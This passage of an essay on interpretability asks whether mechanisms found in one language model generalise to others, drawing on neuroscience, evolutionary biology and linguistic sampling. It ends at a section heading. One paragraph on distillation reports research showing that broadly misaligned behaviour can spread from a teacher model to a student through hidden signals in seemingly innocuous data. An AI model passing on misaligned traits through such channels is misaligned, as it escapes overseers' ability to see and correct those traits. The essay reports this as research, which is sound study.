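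Two models may have different mechanisms even if both complete a sentence correctly and both have a head that attends to the subject's name. A mechanism includes the steps as well as the parts, and the two heads may pass their information to different components. An interpretability researcher who concluded from these similarities that the models share a mechanism would be making the assumption that Sakurai and Katz criticise.

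### How exact the match has to be

Even circuits with the same parts and connections can differ greatly in their settings. The standard example is a circuit in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters that produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire in turn. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of it, varying the strengths of the connections and the properties of the cells, and found that widely different settings could produce virtually indistinguishable rhythms. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic* (2025) uses an extended version of their model and describes its design as three cells joined by seven inhibitory connections.

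A simulation can show only that such variety is possible, but later work supports the result. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) generated pyloric circuits from a different kind of model neuron and kept those whose neurons fired in the same order with similar timing. Across these circuits, seven of the 15 parameters still ranged over more than 94 per cent of their allowed values.

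Real animals vary too, and the variation can affect how they respond to injury. Tamvacakis and colleagues describe an inhibitory connection from C2 to another swim neuron whose strength differs between individual *Tritonia*. All the animals swim normally when uninjured. After researchers cut the pedal commissure, about half of the animals could no longer swim normally, and those animals had the stronger inhibition.

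Two models therefore shouldn't need nearly equal weights for their mechanisms to count as the same, since that standard would treat circuits that work alike as different. It seems about right to require only that the same parts connect in the same way and with the same sign (exciting or inhibiting). But two models that meet this looser standard may still behave differently when damaged or given an unusual input, as the two kinds of *Tritonia* did.

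### Trott's five axes

Trott started from the ways neuroscientists match cells and proposed five axes along which mechanisms in two models might correspond. Three of these axes resemble the neuroscientists' criteria fairly closely.

| Axis | Example of a claim about heads that do job X | Nearest criterion in biology |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Every model has them | None: anatomists leave function out |
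| Development | They appear after about 2 billion tokens of training | Origin in the embryo |
| Position | They are in layer 3, or halfway through the layers | Position |
| Relations | They come in the layer after heads that do job Y | Connections |
| Configuration | Their weights lie in the same region of the space of possible weights | Detailed resemblance |

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next. If "Ms Okafor" appears early in a text, the head makes "Okafor" more likely after a later "Ms". It relies on a head in an earlier layer that attends to the previous token. According to Trott, induction heads correspond across models on four of the scheme's axes, since models of various sizes have them, they form at similar stages of training, they work with a previous-token head, and they tend to sit at similar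 relative depths. Trott suggests that such mechanisms are good candidates for generality because they operate on tokens rather than on categories that people invented, and because they plainly help predict the next token.

Trott then tested development and position on previous-token heads in Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds at each size. Each of the 36 models read ten English stories at 16 points in its training. For a head *h* and a sentence of *n* tokens, the score was

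*R*ₕ = [*A*ₕ(2, 1) + *A*ₕ(3, 2) + … + *A*ₕ(*n*, *n* − 1)] / (*n* − 1),

where *A*ₕ(*i*, *i* − 1) is the share of token *i*'s attention that goes to the token before it. A head that always attended to the previous token and nothing else would score 1.

At all four sizes, each model's highest score began to climb at around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. Trott correlated the curves for every pair of models, and the correlations averaged 0.99 for pairs of the same size and 0.95 for pairs of different sizes. Larger models started slightly earlier, climbed more steeply and reached higher peaks.

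The position of the heads was much less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across model sizes, they tended somewhat towards the middle layers, but there was little agreement beyond that. When Trott scored the heads in another way, the results on development held up but the results on position changed.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Every curve starts low, rises once and levels off, and any two curves of that shape will correlate strongly if they rise at about the same time. A correlation of 0.95 therefore largely reflects how close the onsets were. Heads with a different function that forms at the same stage might correlate nearly as well, and without that comparison it is hard to know how much of the result is specific to previous-token heads.

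The curves also plot the highest-scoring head in each model at each point, which may not be the same head throughout. Pythia-14m has 24 heads and Pythia-410m has 384, so the larger model has many more chances to produce a high score. This might partly explain its higher peak.

Trott's experiment covered one suite of models, all trained on the same data, and measured only where heads attend. Trott acknowledges that attention patterns do not establish what the heads contribute to the model's predictions. A head can appear important without contributing much. In the bracket network, two second-layer heads had output weights about as large as those of working heads, but ablating either one had almost no effect on the network's error.

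### Does sameness require the same function?

Trott calls function the minimum standard for saying that parts of two models do the same thing, and probably the only necessary axis. Owen's definition allows function to vary without limit, and Lillvis and colleagues deliberately avoided using function. Considering where the two models came from largely resolves this disagreement.

Suppose a developer trains an existing model further on medical records. Head 2 of layer 4 in the new model is the old head 2 of layer 4 with altered weights, even if it now does something else. A researcher can say that the part is the same but its function has changed, as with C2 in a sea slug that doesn't swim like *Tritonia*. This is useful because it describes what the extra training did.

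Separately trained models have no such inheritance. If researchers ignore what the heads do, they can compare only the heads' depth, connections and when they formed in training. A middle-layer head that forms around step 1,000 could have almost any function, so Trott is right about these models. Function is also part of the definition of a mechanism, so two models can have corresponding parts without sharing a mechanism.

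But matching function is not enough to show that two models share a mechanism, as *Melibe* and *Dendronotus* show, and relying on it alone can be circular. A researcher who searches each model for the head that best performs a job will always find one, because some head must score highest, so reporting that every model has such a head adds little. The other axes can provide independent evidence if the researcher did not use them in the search. For example, it is new evidence if the top-scoring head in each model also feeds an induction head in a later layer.

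Lillvis and colleagues checked the anatomical and chemical features they used to identify a neuron in *Pleurobranchaea*, where its role in swimming was already known, before relying on them in species where it lacked that role. Interpretability researchers could likewise test an easily measured marker, such as an attention pattern, on a few models where experiments have established each head's role. They would then use it on other models only if it had identified the right heads in those first few.

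### Matching up to a rotation

Features raise another difficulty because they are directions in a network's internal space, and directions in two networks may not be directly comparable. Rotating a transformer's residual stream and adjusting the weights to compensate would leave its outputs essentially the same. Little in training favours one orientation over another, so two models trained from different random seeds can end up with the same features pointing in different directions. Attention patterns do not have this problem because such a rotation leaves them unchanged.

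*Polymorphism Is Rotation* uses sparse autoencoders to test this idea on nine seeds of Pythia-70m. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of features for a model's internal activity. Its encoder detects which features are present, and its decoder reconstructs the activity from them. Researchers often compare two models by checking whether their dictionaries contain similar decoder directions. By that measure the seeds agree very well, with at least 99 per cent of features in the middle layers having a reasonably close partner in another seed.

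Using the dictionary gave a very different result. Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average. When the dictionary from one seed had to rebuild another seed's activity, the average score fell below zero in every layer from the third onwards. The paper then finds the rotation *R* that brings the second seed's activity, *B*, as close as possible to the first seed's activity, *A*, on the same text:

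*R* = the rotation that minimises ‖*BR* − *A*‖.

After this one correction, the scores rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. The rotations' average distance from no rotation was 31.99, close to the √(2 × 512) = 32 expected for a random rotation in a space of 512 dimensions. The seeds' coordinates therefore seem to have been unrelated.

This makes the agreement between decoder directions hard to explain. The dictionaries had about 4,000 features each. In 512 dimensions, the closest match to a given direction among 4,000 random ones has a cosine similarity of less than 0.2, yet the paper reports averages above 0.9 before any rotation. Random rotation should have destroyed that agreement. The dictionaries may have started training from the same random values and kept some of their original directions, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about the models.

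The high scores after rotation are also weaker evidence than they appear. In the bracket network, a dictionary scored between 0.94 and 0.98 on random noise with the same average and correlations as the real activity, while rotated activity from another seed scored 0.98 or 0.99. So a rotation that aligned only the overall shape of the data, and none of the individual features, might score nearly as high.

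A more direct test is whether the same features fire on the same tokens. In Pythia-70m, the average correlation between a feature's firing in two seeds rose from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44 after rotation, depending on the layer. In the best layer, about half of the features reached 0.5. So rotation reveals a correspondence that would be missed without it, but many features still have no good match.

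The evidence for shared mechanisms is weaker still. For the bracket network, the paper uses the effect of ablating each component in one seed to predict the effect in four others, after aligning their weights as well as possible. The correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69, below the target of 0.99 set beforehand, even though all five networks had the same input and output weights and behaved almost identically. These results indicate that the networks divide the computation differently among their components, although the paper's description of them as computing the same function in rotated coordinates may be roughly true of their overall activity.

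Rotating one model's representations before comparing them with another's is reasonable in principle, because two models can have the same structure in different orientations. But a rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 adjustable numbers, enough to make unrelated data look somewhat alike. Researchers should therefore fit the rotation on one set of texts and test the match on another. They should also fit one rotation for all the features in a layer, since a separate rotation for each feature could align any direction with any other.

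### Verdict: adapt the anatomists' criteria

Interpretability researchers should identify a part the way anatomists do, by requiring several features that together pick out only that part, as Lillvis and colleagues did for C2. If two models were trained separately, researchers should also require the parts to have the same function, because the models have no shared ancestry that could make the parts the same despite different functions. If one model descends from another, researchers should follow the anatomists and record separately whether the part is the same and whether it has the same function.

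A claim that separately trained models share a mechanism should rest on three findings: the components do the same job, they connect to one another in the same way, and they are similar in at least one respect that was not used to find them, such as when they form in training or their relative depth. The weights need not be equal, and head numbers and the presence of duplicates should not affect the decision. Researchers can reserve the congruence test for models whose lineage is known.

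Researchers should say that models have "the same mechanism" only if they have traced the connections in each one. Most comparisons don't yet do this, and doing it for dozens of models is a lot of work. Researchers who have shown only that each model contains a head with the right attention pattern can still publish a useful result, but they should say only that the models have heads with similar attention patterns.

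## Telling inherited similarity from independent convergence

Whether a mechanism found in two models is likely to appear in a third depends on why the first two share it. If both came from further training of the same base model, they probably inherited the mechanism from its weights, and other models built on that base are likely to have it too. If the two were trained separately, something in their data, design or task may favour the mechanism, and it could then also appear in models unrelated to either.

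Biologists call similarity inherited from a common ancestor *homology* and similarity that arose independently *convergence*. The same pair of organs can show both.

### Wings and eyes

McCune and Schimenti (2012) write in *Using Genetic Networks and Homology to Understand the Evolution of Phenotypic Traits* that a careful statement of homology specifies both the trait and the group of animals. Bird and bat wings, for example, are homologous as forelimbs of four-limbed vertebrates but not as wings. Insect wings are homologous with one another but not with the wings of birds or bats.

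Eyes are a harder case. Octopuses and humans both have camera eyes, in which a lens focuses light onto a retina. According to *The new biology*, an often-cited 1977 study concluded that light-sensing cells had evolved independently 40 to 65 times. In the 1990s, geneticists found that similar eye defects in flies, mice and humans come from mutations in corresponding genes, called *Pax6* in vertebrates and *eyeless* in flies. The two genes are partly interchangeable. *Primer and interviews* reports that when biologists activated mouse *Pax6* in the wrong tissues of developing flies, the flies grew extra eye facets there.

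Octopuses and humans have a homologous gene, *Pax6*, inherited from a common ancestor, but their camera eyes are convergent. McCune and Schimenti explain that, according to the family tree of animals, the last common ancestor of molluscs and vertebrates had *Pax6* but no camera eye, so the two lineages must have recruited the gene separately. The anatomy fits this account. *Transcriptome Analysis of Nautilus and Pygmy Squid Developing Eye* points out that invertebrates and vertebrates have different types of light-sensing cell, which face towards the light in invertebrates and away from it in vertebrates.

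Biologists call this combination *deep homology*. *Deep homology and the origins of evolutionary novelty* (2009) traces animal eyes, vertebrate limbs and the horns of giant beetles to changes in genetic circuits that early animals already had. In *Co-option of the limb patterning program in cephalopod eye development* (2022), Neal, McCulloch and colleagues found that the developing lens of a cephalopod, the group that includes squid and octopuses, uses the genes that lay out limbs in other animals, even though a lens does not correspond to a limb. Shared genes are therefore weak evidence that two structures correspond.

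### What each kind of similarity supports

McCune and Schimenti write that findings in laboratory animals apply to other species because of homology, which is similarity inherited from a common ancestor. The basic machinery for switching genes on and off is much the same in all animals, plants and fungi, so a biologist can study it in flies. Only vertebrates have livers, so research on the liver needs a vertebrate. Homology gives a reason to expect a trait only among the common ancestor's descendants, and even they sometimes lose it, as snakes lost their legs. It also gives no reason to think that the trait is especially useful.

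Convergence supports predictions about unrelated cases. *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026) explains that when a mutation recurs in separate lineages of a virus or in different tumours, it can indicate that the lineages faced the same selection pressure, but only if a family tree rules out recent common ancestry. Dolphins, tuna and the extinct ichthyosaurs evolved streamlined bodies separately, so a biologist could reasonably expect an undiscovered fast swimmer to be streamlined too, whatever its ancestry.

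This expectation applies to the body's shape, not to how the embryo builds it. *Developmental Principles* gives three possible explanations when distant species have similar structures: a common ancestor already had the genes, the same mechanism evolved twice, or different mechanisms produced similar results. It calls the second explanation "inherently unlikely" and counts only the third as genuine convergence.

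Something as complicated as an eye may work differently inside each time it evolves independently, but the discs in Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' separately trained clock-addition networks suggest that neural networks can arrive at the same mechanism repeatedly. That task was very simple, and we don't yet know how far the result extends to large language models. Still, interpretability researchers have less reason than biologists to assume that independently acquired abilities work differently inside.

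### Why two models may be alike

Historical linguists have to sort similarities in much the same way. Dimmendaal, in a textbook chapter on comparing languages, lists chance, sound symbolism, borrowing and shared inheritance as sources of similarity. Many unrelated languages have a word like "mama" for mother, probably because of a common pressure, since babies find those sounds easy. In Mbabaram, an Australian language, the word for dog was also "dog", purely by chance.

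Similarities between AI models have roughly corresponding sources.

| Source of similarity | Nearest parallel | Is it descent? |
|---|---|---|
| Copied weights | Inheritance | Yes |
| Training on another model's output | Borrowing | No, but the models are not independent |
| Same training data or tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) | Two languages borrowing from a third | No |
| Same design | Deep homology | No |
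| Same task | Common pressure | No |
| Coincidence | Chance | No |

Only copying weights counts as descent in the biological sense, because only then does part of one model continue as part of another. Even then the analogy is imperfect, because developers can make a new model by averaging the weights of several others, so its parents may come from different generations.

Random starting weights have no good biological parallel. Two training runs that begin from the same random weights have a kind of common ancestor, but it had no learned mechanisms to pass on. A shared start can still make the models less independent, and researchers can overlook it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that a released set of Pythia models had the same starting weights, although these were supposed to differ. The researchers had to retrain two models themselves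 to compare different starting weights.

Training a model on another model's output, known as distillation, can transmit more than the text appears to contain. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues took a "teacher" model that preferred owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The journal version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, reports that broadly misaligned behaviour can also spread this way. Cloud and colleagues originally found the effect only when the teacher and student shared a base model, so it seemed limited to models in the same family.

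Tang and colleagues have since shown that this transfer can occur between model families. They gave small models a preference for an animal, trained students on the models' number sequences, and compared these students with controls trained on numbers from unbiased models. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of students had a stronger preference than any control, and the median increase over matched controls was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in starting weights and in the order of their training data, 19 per cent of students had a stronger preference than any control, and the median increase was less than one point. Between Pythia and OLMo, a family with a different design, the figures were 14 per cent and 2.5 points.

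Students in this setting therefore acquired the teacher's preference much more readily when they shared its base model. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from finished text, they acquired the preference whether or not they shared the teacher's base model, and sharing it gave no consistent advantage. These experiments mostly concerned animal preferences in small models, and the students' mechanisms may have differed from the teachers' even when the preferences matched. They do show that different base models do not guarantee independence.

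Thomason's *Linguistic areas and language history* describes a demanding test for showing that one language borrowed from another. The two languages must have had close enough contact and share several independent features, and those features must have been absent from the borrower and present in the supposed source before the contact. A similar test for distillation would require a record of the training data and a copy of the student from before it was trained on the teacher's output. Tang and colleagues could meet this test because they controlled the training, but outsiders studying commercial models usually cannot. Thomason reports that even for the Balkan languages, after more than a century of research, linguists agree little about where most of the famous shared features came from. Web text that contains the output of many models could make the origins of features shared by AI models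 similarly hard to trace.

Shared data can make two models similar because both copied a detail from it, or because a general pattern in it pushed both toward the same solution. If two models reproduce the same misprint, they were probably trained on the same document. But if both represent numbers in tens, the reason may just be that people everywhere write numbers that way, in which case a model trained on entirely different documents would do it too.

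Finding that separately trained transformers are similar is not enough to attribute the similarity to their task, because it may come from their shared design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models from eight families with a standard measure of how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs. Trained models had an average similarity of 0.612, while models with random weights scored 0.864. Untrained models have learned nothing, so their similarity must come from their design and the inputs. Training changes the arrangement, so the similarity between trained models may also have other sources.

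### The case of number representations

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, separated several of these causes for one small part of language models, the way they represent numbers. Each token enters a model as a list of values called its embedding. The tokenizer that Fu and colleagues used for their own models gives every whole number from 0 to 999 a single token, so a model has one embedding for 7, another for 8, and so on. They looked for waves in these embeddings as the numbers count upwards. If *v*(*n*) is the embedding of *n* and there are *N* numbers, the strength of the wave that repeats every *T* numbers is

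*P*(*T*) = ‖Σ *v*(*n*) exp(−2πi*n*/*T*)‖² / *N*,

where the sum runs over all the numbers.

Every system examined had strong spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. The systems included transformers such as GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, newer non-transformer models, and word embeddings that predate large language models. Because these designs are so unrelated, the shared pattern looks like strong evidence that learning to predict text leads to a structured understanding of numbers.

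However, Fu and colleagues found the same spikes without using a model, by counting how often each number occurs in the training text. People write round numbers such as 50 and 200 more often than neighbouring numbers, which is probably enough to create a pattern that repeats every ten numbers.

Fu and colleagues then tested whether the embeddings contain anything more useful. They fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that divides the space of embeddings with flat boundaries, to predict the remainder when a number is divided by 2, 5 or 10. They scored it with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect:

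κ = 100 × (accuracy − 1/*T*) / (1 − 1/*T*).

They trained a transformer, a linear recurrent network called Gated DeltaNet and an LSTM (an older recurrent design) on the same 10 billion tokens. Recurrent networks read text one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. For period 2, the probe scored 96 on the transformer and 95 on Gated DeltaNet. For period 10, it scored 85 and 78. A score of 85 here means the probe was right about 87 per cent of the time. On the LSTM, the probe did no better than chance for any period, even though the LSTM's spike at 10 was larger than the transformer's.

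The comparison is flawed because the LSTM was trained with a different algorithm from the other two. When all three were trained with the same algorithm, the transformer and Gated DeltaNet scored about 72 and 70 for period 10. The gap is still far too large for the training algorithm to explain.

### How a spike can be useless

Fu and colleagues proved that a spike can be as tall as one likes even when no linear probe does more than slightly better than guessing. Their proof uses one-number embeddings and works even for telling odd numbers from even ones. For example, for the numbers 0 to 7, let *v*(*n*) be the remainder when *n* is divided by 2, plus *B* times *n*/2 rounded down.

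| *n* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *v*(*n*) if *B* = 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| *v*(*n*) if *B* = 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 10 |

For period 2, the formula for the wave's strength subtracts the sum of the odd numbers' values from the sum of the even numbers' values, squares the result and divides by 8. The difference is −4 in both rows, so the strength is 2 in both. In the first row, a boundary at 0.65 separates the even numbers from the odd ones. In the second row, even and odd numbers alternate along the line, and no single boundary classifies more than five of the eight correctly. With a thousand numbers alternating this way, the best possible accuracy would be 50.1 per cent.

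The spike depends only on the average position of each class, while the probe's accuracy also depends on how widely the members of each class are scattered. In the LSTM, the scatter was so large that it hid the differences between the averages. If there is no wave, the classes have the same average, and a probe fitted by logistic regression, the method Fu and colleagues used, cannot tell them apart.

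All the systems have converged on spikes, but only some have also converged on embeddings from which a simple classifier can determine the remainder.

### Removing a cause and training again

To find out what produces each property, Fu and colleagues trained a new transformer for each change to the training text or to how much of it the model could process at once. They kept the design and training algorithm the same.

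| Change | Spikes at 2, 5 and 10? | Kappa for period 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers visible at a time | Yes | 77.2 |
| At most one number visible at a time | Yes | 45.0 |
| Only two tokens visible at a time | Yes | 40.6 |
| Runs of numbers swapped in from other documents | Yes | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced at random, with overall frequencies kept | Yes | About 0 |

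The last row shows that the frequencies of numbers are enough to produce the spikes. A model trained on that text could learn which numbers are common, but not which belong together or which words surround them. The rows above it show that readable remainders depend on several kinds of information. Swapping in numbers from other documents, which breaks the link between a number and its text, lowered the score more than hiding all the other numbers did. But the score was also much lower with one visible number than with eight, so the model must learn something from seeing numbers together.

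Fu and colleagues also added residual connections to the LSTM, which are shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it unchanged. The score rose from chance to 85 for period 2 and 39 for period 10. Most of the LSTM's failure on odd and even numbers therefore came from lacking a component that developers can add to many designs, not from recurrence itself. Residual connections play a role a little like that of *Pax6*. Networks that have them can develop similar structures independently, and a researcher who compared only such networks might wrongly conclude that the task alone caused the similarity.

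Fu and colleagues showed that uneven frequencies are sufficient for spikes, but they did not train a model on text in which every number was equally common, so they did not show that uneven frequencies are necessary. Their work on arithmetic suggests that spikes may arise without them.

The transformers in that work were trained only on addition problems, with no ordinary text. Suppose a model adds 457,812 and 231,405, and its tokenizer splits numbers into groups of three digits. The last token of the answer is 217, the remainder when 812 + 405 is divided by 1,000. The network therefore has to work with remainders, and 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1,000. Networks trained on such problems developed the familiar spikes and had almost perfect probe scores. When every number and sum fit in one token, so that no remainders were needed, the representations varied with the seed and the training algorithm,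 and the probes failed.

Spikes thus have at least two possible causes, which is a general problem for removal experiments. If researchers removed the uneven frequencies and the spikes remained, the frequencies might still have caused them in the original model, with another cause taking over in the altered one. Geneticists face the same problem when they disable a gene that has a working backup. Researchers can address it by removing the suspected causes together as well as one at a time.

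Changing the number system gave more direct evidence of a common pressure. Networks trained to add in base 15 had readable remainders for 3, 5 and 15, instead of the 2, 5 and 10 found in base 10. Networks trained in base 16 had none. Fu and colleagues explain this by the fact that 10 and 15 can be split into smaller factors with no common divisor greater than 1 (2 × 5 and 3 × 5), while 16 cannot. If dividing the base were enough, the base 16 networks should have had readable remainders for 2, 4 and 8. The explanation fits, but three bases are weak evidence for it. It predicts readable remainders in base 12, which is 3 × 4, but not in base 9, and training small networks in those bases would test this.

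Given these results, a new kind of language model trained on ordinary text will very probably have spikes at 2, 5 and 10, even if its design has nothing in common with today's. Predicting that it will also have readable remainders requires more information about its design and data. The list of periods may not be fixed, either. All eight existing models that Fu and colleagues probed did well on 2, 5 and 10, but seven were close to chance on 7. The exception was DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest, which scored 84.

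These results concern how models store numbers, so they don't establish that models use the remainders in the same way. But researchers could test a circuit with the same procedure, by removing its supposed cause from the training of otherwise identical models and checking whether the circuit still forms. Biologists can seldom run a similar test. They can watch bacteria evolve for thousands of generations in altered conditions, but they can't repeat the evolution of the eye without light.

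### Verdict: keep the distinction, drop the priority for homology

Interpretability researchers should adopt biology's distinction between inherited and independent similarity, and state which one they are claiming and at what level. The statement "both models have induction heads" is incomplete if one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other. Researchers who claim convergence should report what is known about shared weights, distillation, data, tokenizer and design. If developers have not disclosed these, researchers should say that the origin of the similarity is unknown.

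Researchers comparing AI models should not follow biologists in valuing homology, or similarity inherited from a common ancestor, above convergence. Biologists have good reason to do so, because they use homology to reconstruct the tree of life, to which all their subjects belong. AI models have no single common ancestor. The universality hypothesis is about models trained separately, so evidence from a dozen descendants of one base model is barely relevant to it, however consistent the results are. How much to discount evidence from partly related models is a matter of statistical correction.

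Inherited similarity is a better guide than independent convergence, however, when a safety team has found a dangerous mechanism in a base model and needs to decide which other models might have it. Many models in use are fine-tuned versions of a few base models, so the team should assume that any model fine-tuned from the affected one has the mechanism until tests show otherwise. The team doesn't need to know why the mechanism arose.

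The strongest evidence for a claim about models in general comes from removing the supposed cause and retraining. This is affordable at about 300 million parameters, the size Fu and colleagues used, but far too expensive for the largest models. Researchers who cannot retrain should at least compare models that differ in the supposed cause, and should call the explanation a hypothesis.

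## Choosing which models to examine, and how many

Linguists can't study all 7,000 living languages, so they have argued for decades about which ones to pick. The choice matters because some findings didn't hold up when someone studied a different sample of languages. Interpretability researchers face the same choice with models, although they can also train new ones.

### How linguists choose languages

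Greenberg based many of the 45 universals on a sample of 30 languages, mostly ones that were already familiar or had a decent published grammar. Seven were European, and only two came from Oceania, which has well over a thousand languages. Greenberg admitted the bias but thought that anything true of all 30 had a fair chance of being true of nearly all languages.

*Sampling for variety* (Miestamo, Bakker and Arppe, 2016) uses three terms that help in judging such a sample. The *universe* is everything the claim covers, the *frame* is the part of it that researchers can access, and the *sample* is what they examine. If the claim is about what human languages can be like, the universe includes extinct languages and ones nobody has ever spoken, while the frame contains only described languages. The paper cites a rough estimate that 233,000 languages have disappeared. Bickel, in *Quantitative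 Methods in Typology*, estimates that at least 500,000 have existed.

A sample can represent the frame perfectly and still mislead about the universe. In *Large Linguistic Areas and Language Sampling*, Dryer (1989) imagines a world with 1,000 languages. One family has 900 languages, all with subject-verb-object order, as in English. Ten other families have ten languages each, all with the verb last. A proportional sample would suggest that languages strongly favour the English order, but that order is common only because one family grew large. Ten of the 11 families put the verb last, which is better evidence of what languages tend to do, provided the families had no contact. A popular base model with 900 fine-tuned descendants would distort a survey of AI models in the same way.

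Something similar had happened with real languages. In a proportional sample of 402 languages, 45 per cent put the verb last and 42 per cent used the English order, but Dryer pointed out that about 40 per cent of the languages with the English order belonged to one family, Niger-Congo. When Dryer counted genera instead, as in the later work, verb-last order was ahead in all five of the continental areas used at that time, by 111 genera to 57 overall. In Africa, though, the count was only 22 to 21, so reclassifying a single genus could have changed the conclusion.

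Claims of the form "if a language has X, it has Y" are harder to explain by history, but a skewed sample can produce them too. Johanna Nichols reported that verb-first languages are especially likely to be "head-marking", which roughly means marking grammatical relations on the verb and not on the nouns. Ten of the 13 verb-first languages in the sample came from North America. Eight of those ten were head-marking, and none of the other three were. But head-marking was common in North America whatever the word order. It appeared in 15 of the 23 languages sampled there and 2 of the 36 sampled elsewhere. The link may therefore reflect geography alone. An interpretability researcher could make the same mistake if most of the models with a certain design came from one developer.

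Dryer's method is for estimating which features languages tend to have, which requires independent cases. Dryer doubted that anyone could find many more than ten fully independent languages. Linguists who want to know what kinds of language exist, including rare kinds, build a *variety sample* instead. Including related languages is less of a problem in a variety sample, so it can be much larger. In the simplest version that Miestamo and colleagues describe, researchers take one language from each of 521 genera. Interpretability researchers looking for counterexamples need a variety sample of models, but they should not use its counts to estimate how common a mechanism is.

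Linguists now also have much better data. *Grambank reveals the importance of genealogical constraints on linguistic diversity* (Skirgård, Haynie and colleagues, 2023) introduced a database of 195 grammatical features in 2,467 languages and dialects. The older World Atlas of Language Structures covers about as many languages, but 84 per cent of its entries are blank, compared with 24 per cent in Grambank. Each feature in the atlas has its own set of languages, whereas Grambank's compilers worked through the whole questionnaire for one language at a time, so users can compare many features across the same languages. According to the Max Planck Society's *Enduring patterns in the world's languages* (2025), the researchers who tested 191 proposed universals could use Grambank data on more than 1,700 languages.

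In interpretability research today, different groups study different mechanisms in different models. For example, one group looks for induction heads in some models, and another looks for number representations in others. Running a shared list of tests on every model in a fixed set would be more useful than another dozen separate studies, because it would show which mechanisms occur together.

### What a run of successes can show

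Suppose a researcher examines *n* models and finds the mechanism in all of them. If a fraction *p* of the population lacks it, the chance of seeing no exceptions in *n* independent random draws is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Independent cases, no exceptions | Upper bound on the exception rate |
|---|---|
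| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 500 | 0.6% |

If a researcher finds the mechanism in all five models examined, it could still be missing from almost half of the population. This estimate is a best case because it assumes that the models are independent and that the researcher drew them at random.

The same arithmetic gives the sample size needed to support a claim like the one about clock addition, that at least 90 per cent of a certain kind of network form a disc. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, a researcher would need 29 networks with no exceptions, or 100 with no more than four exceptions.

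Claims that allow no exceptions need far more cases. Piantadosi and Gibson (2013), in *Quantitative Standards for Absolute Linguistic Universals*, asked how often a linguist would declare a type of language impossible merely because the sample lacked it. They simulated samples of different sizes for 138 features from the World Atlas and counted how often an existing type failed to appear. Their main result, reproduced in Bickel's *Beyond universals*, was that keeping this error to 5 per cent took between about 250 and nearly 1,500 languages, depending on the sampling method used to estimate how common each type really is.

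Piantadosi and Gibson suggest 500 independent languages as a rule of thumb, but there are probably not that many. The atlas had 212 language families, and even families are not fully independent. Piantadosi and Gibson conclude that surveys of languages can very rarely justify an absolute universal and that linguists would need some other method.

The simulation requires many more cases than the 59 in the table because many real types of language are rarer than one in 20. For example, every language in one linguist's sample that put words like "this" after the noun also put adjectives after it, but Dryer's sample of 542 languages contained six exceptions, in four genera, compared with 63 genera that fitted the pattern. Bickel gives the example of Chintang, a language of Nepal, whose speakers can freely rearrange the prefixes on a verb, although linguists had claimed that the parts of a word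 come in a fixed order unless changing the order changes the meaning.

Nobody knows how rare the exceptions to a typical mechanism are in neural networks, so the figure of 500 doesn't carry over to them directly. Researchers can get 500 independent training runs of a tiny network without much trouble, but getting 500 independently designed large language models is as unrealistic as getting 500 independent languages.

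### Two monkeys

Neuroscientists often work with far smaller samples. In *What to do if N is two?* (2021), Pascal Fries and Eric Maris quote a saying from research on awake monkeys: "One monkey is an anecdote, two monkeys are perpetual truth." They say this captures the field's current standard for publication.

Fries and Maris reject the second half of the saying. They argue that finding the same effect in two animals does not support a useful conclusion about the species, which would require more animals. When a study can't use more, they think the best option is often to pool the data as if it came from one animal and to limit the conclusion to the animals studied. On this view, a study of two monkeys supports the same kind of conclusion as a study of one.

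The two-animal convention is partly defensible, depending on what the researcher is trying to rule out. Suppose that either 95 per cent of macaques have some response or only 10 per cent do. Finding it in two out of two animals favours the first possibility by about 90 to 1, since 0.95² / 0.10² is about 90. A second animal is therefore a good check against having recorded from an unusual one. But if the alternative is that 60 per cent have the response, the same result favours 95 per cent by only about 2.5 to 1. Two cases are enough for a general conclusion only if the researcher already has good reason to think the population is nearly uniform.

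Bali and colleagues found poorly repeatable middle-layer heads, which is evidence against assuming this for neural networks. A second run is still well worth doing because it can quickly expose a fluke.

Neuroscientists also concentrate on a few species, partly because those species have established tools and many earlier results. This can work very well for discovery. In 1929 the physiologist August Krogh observed that many problems are easiest to study in some particular animal. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley later used a squid nerve fibre, which can be nearly a millimetre thick, to work out how nerve impulses travel. Their account applied, with modifications, to many other animals, but biologists had to examine those animals to find out. Without such checks, someone who had studied only *Melibe* among Sakurai and Katz's sea slugs would have been wrong about how *Dendronotus* generates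 its swimming rhythm.

GPT-2 small and the Pythia models are good places to discover a mechanism because they are small, free to download and familiar to interpretability researchers. But because researchers choose them for convenience, finding a mechanism in them is poor evidence of how widespread it is.

### More seeds or more recipes

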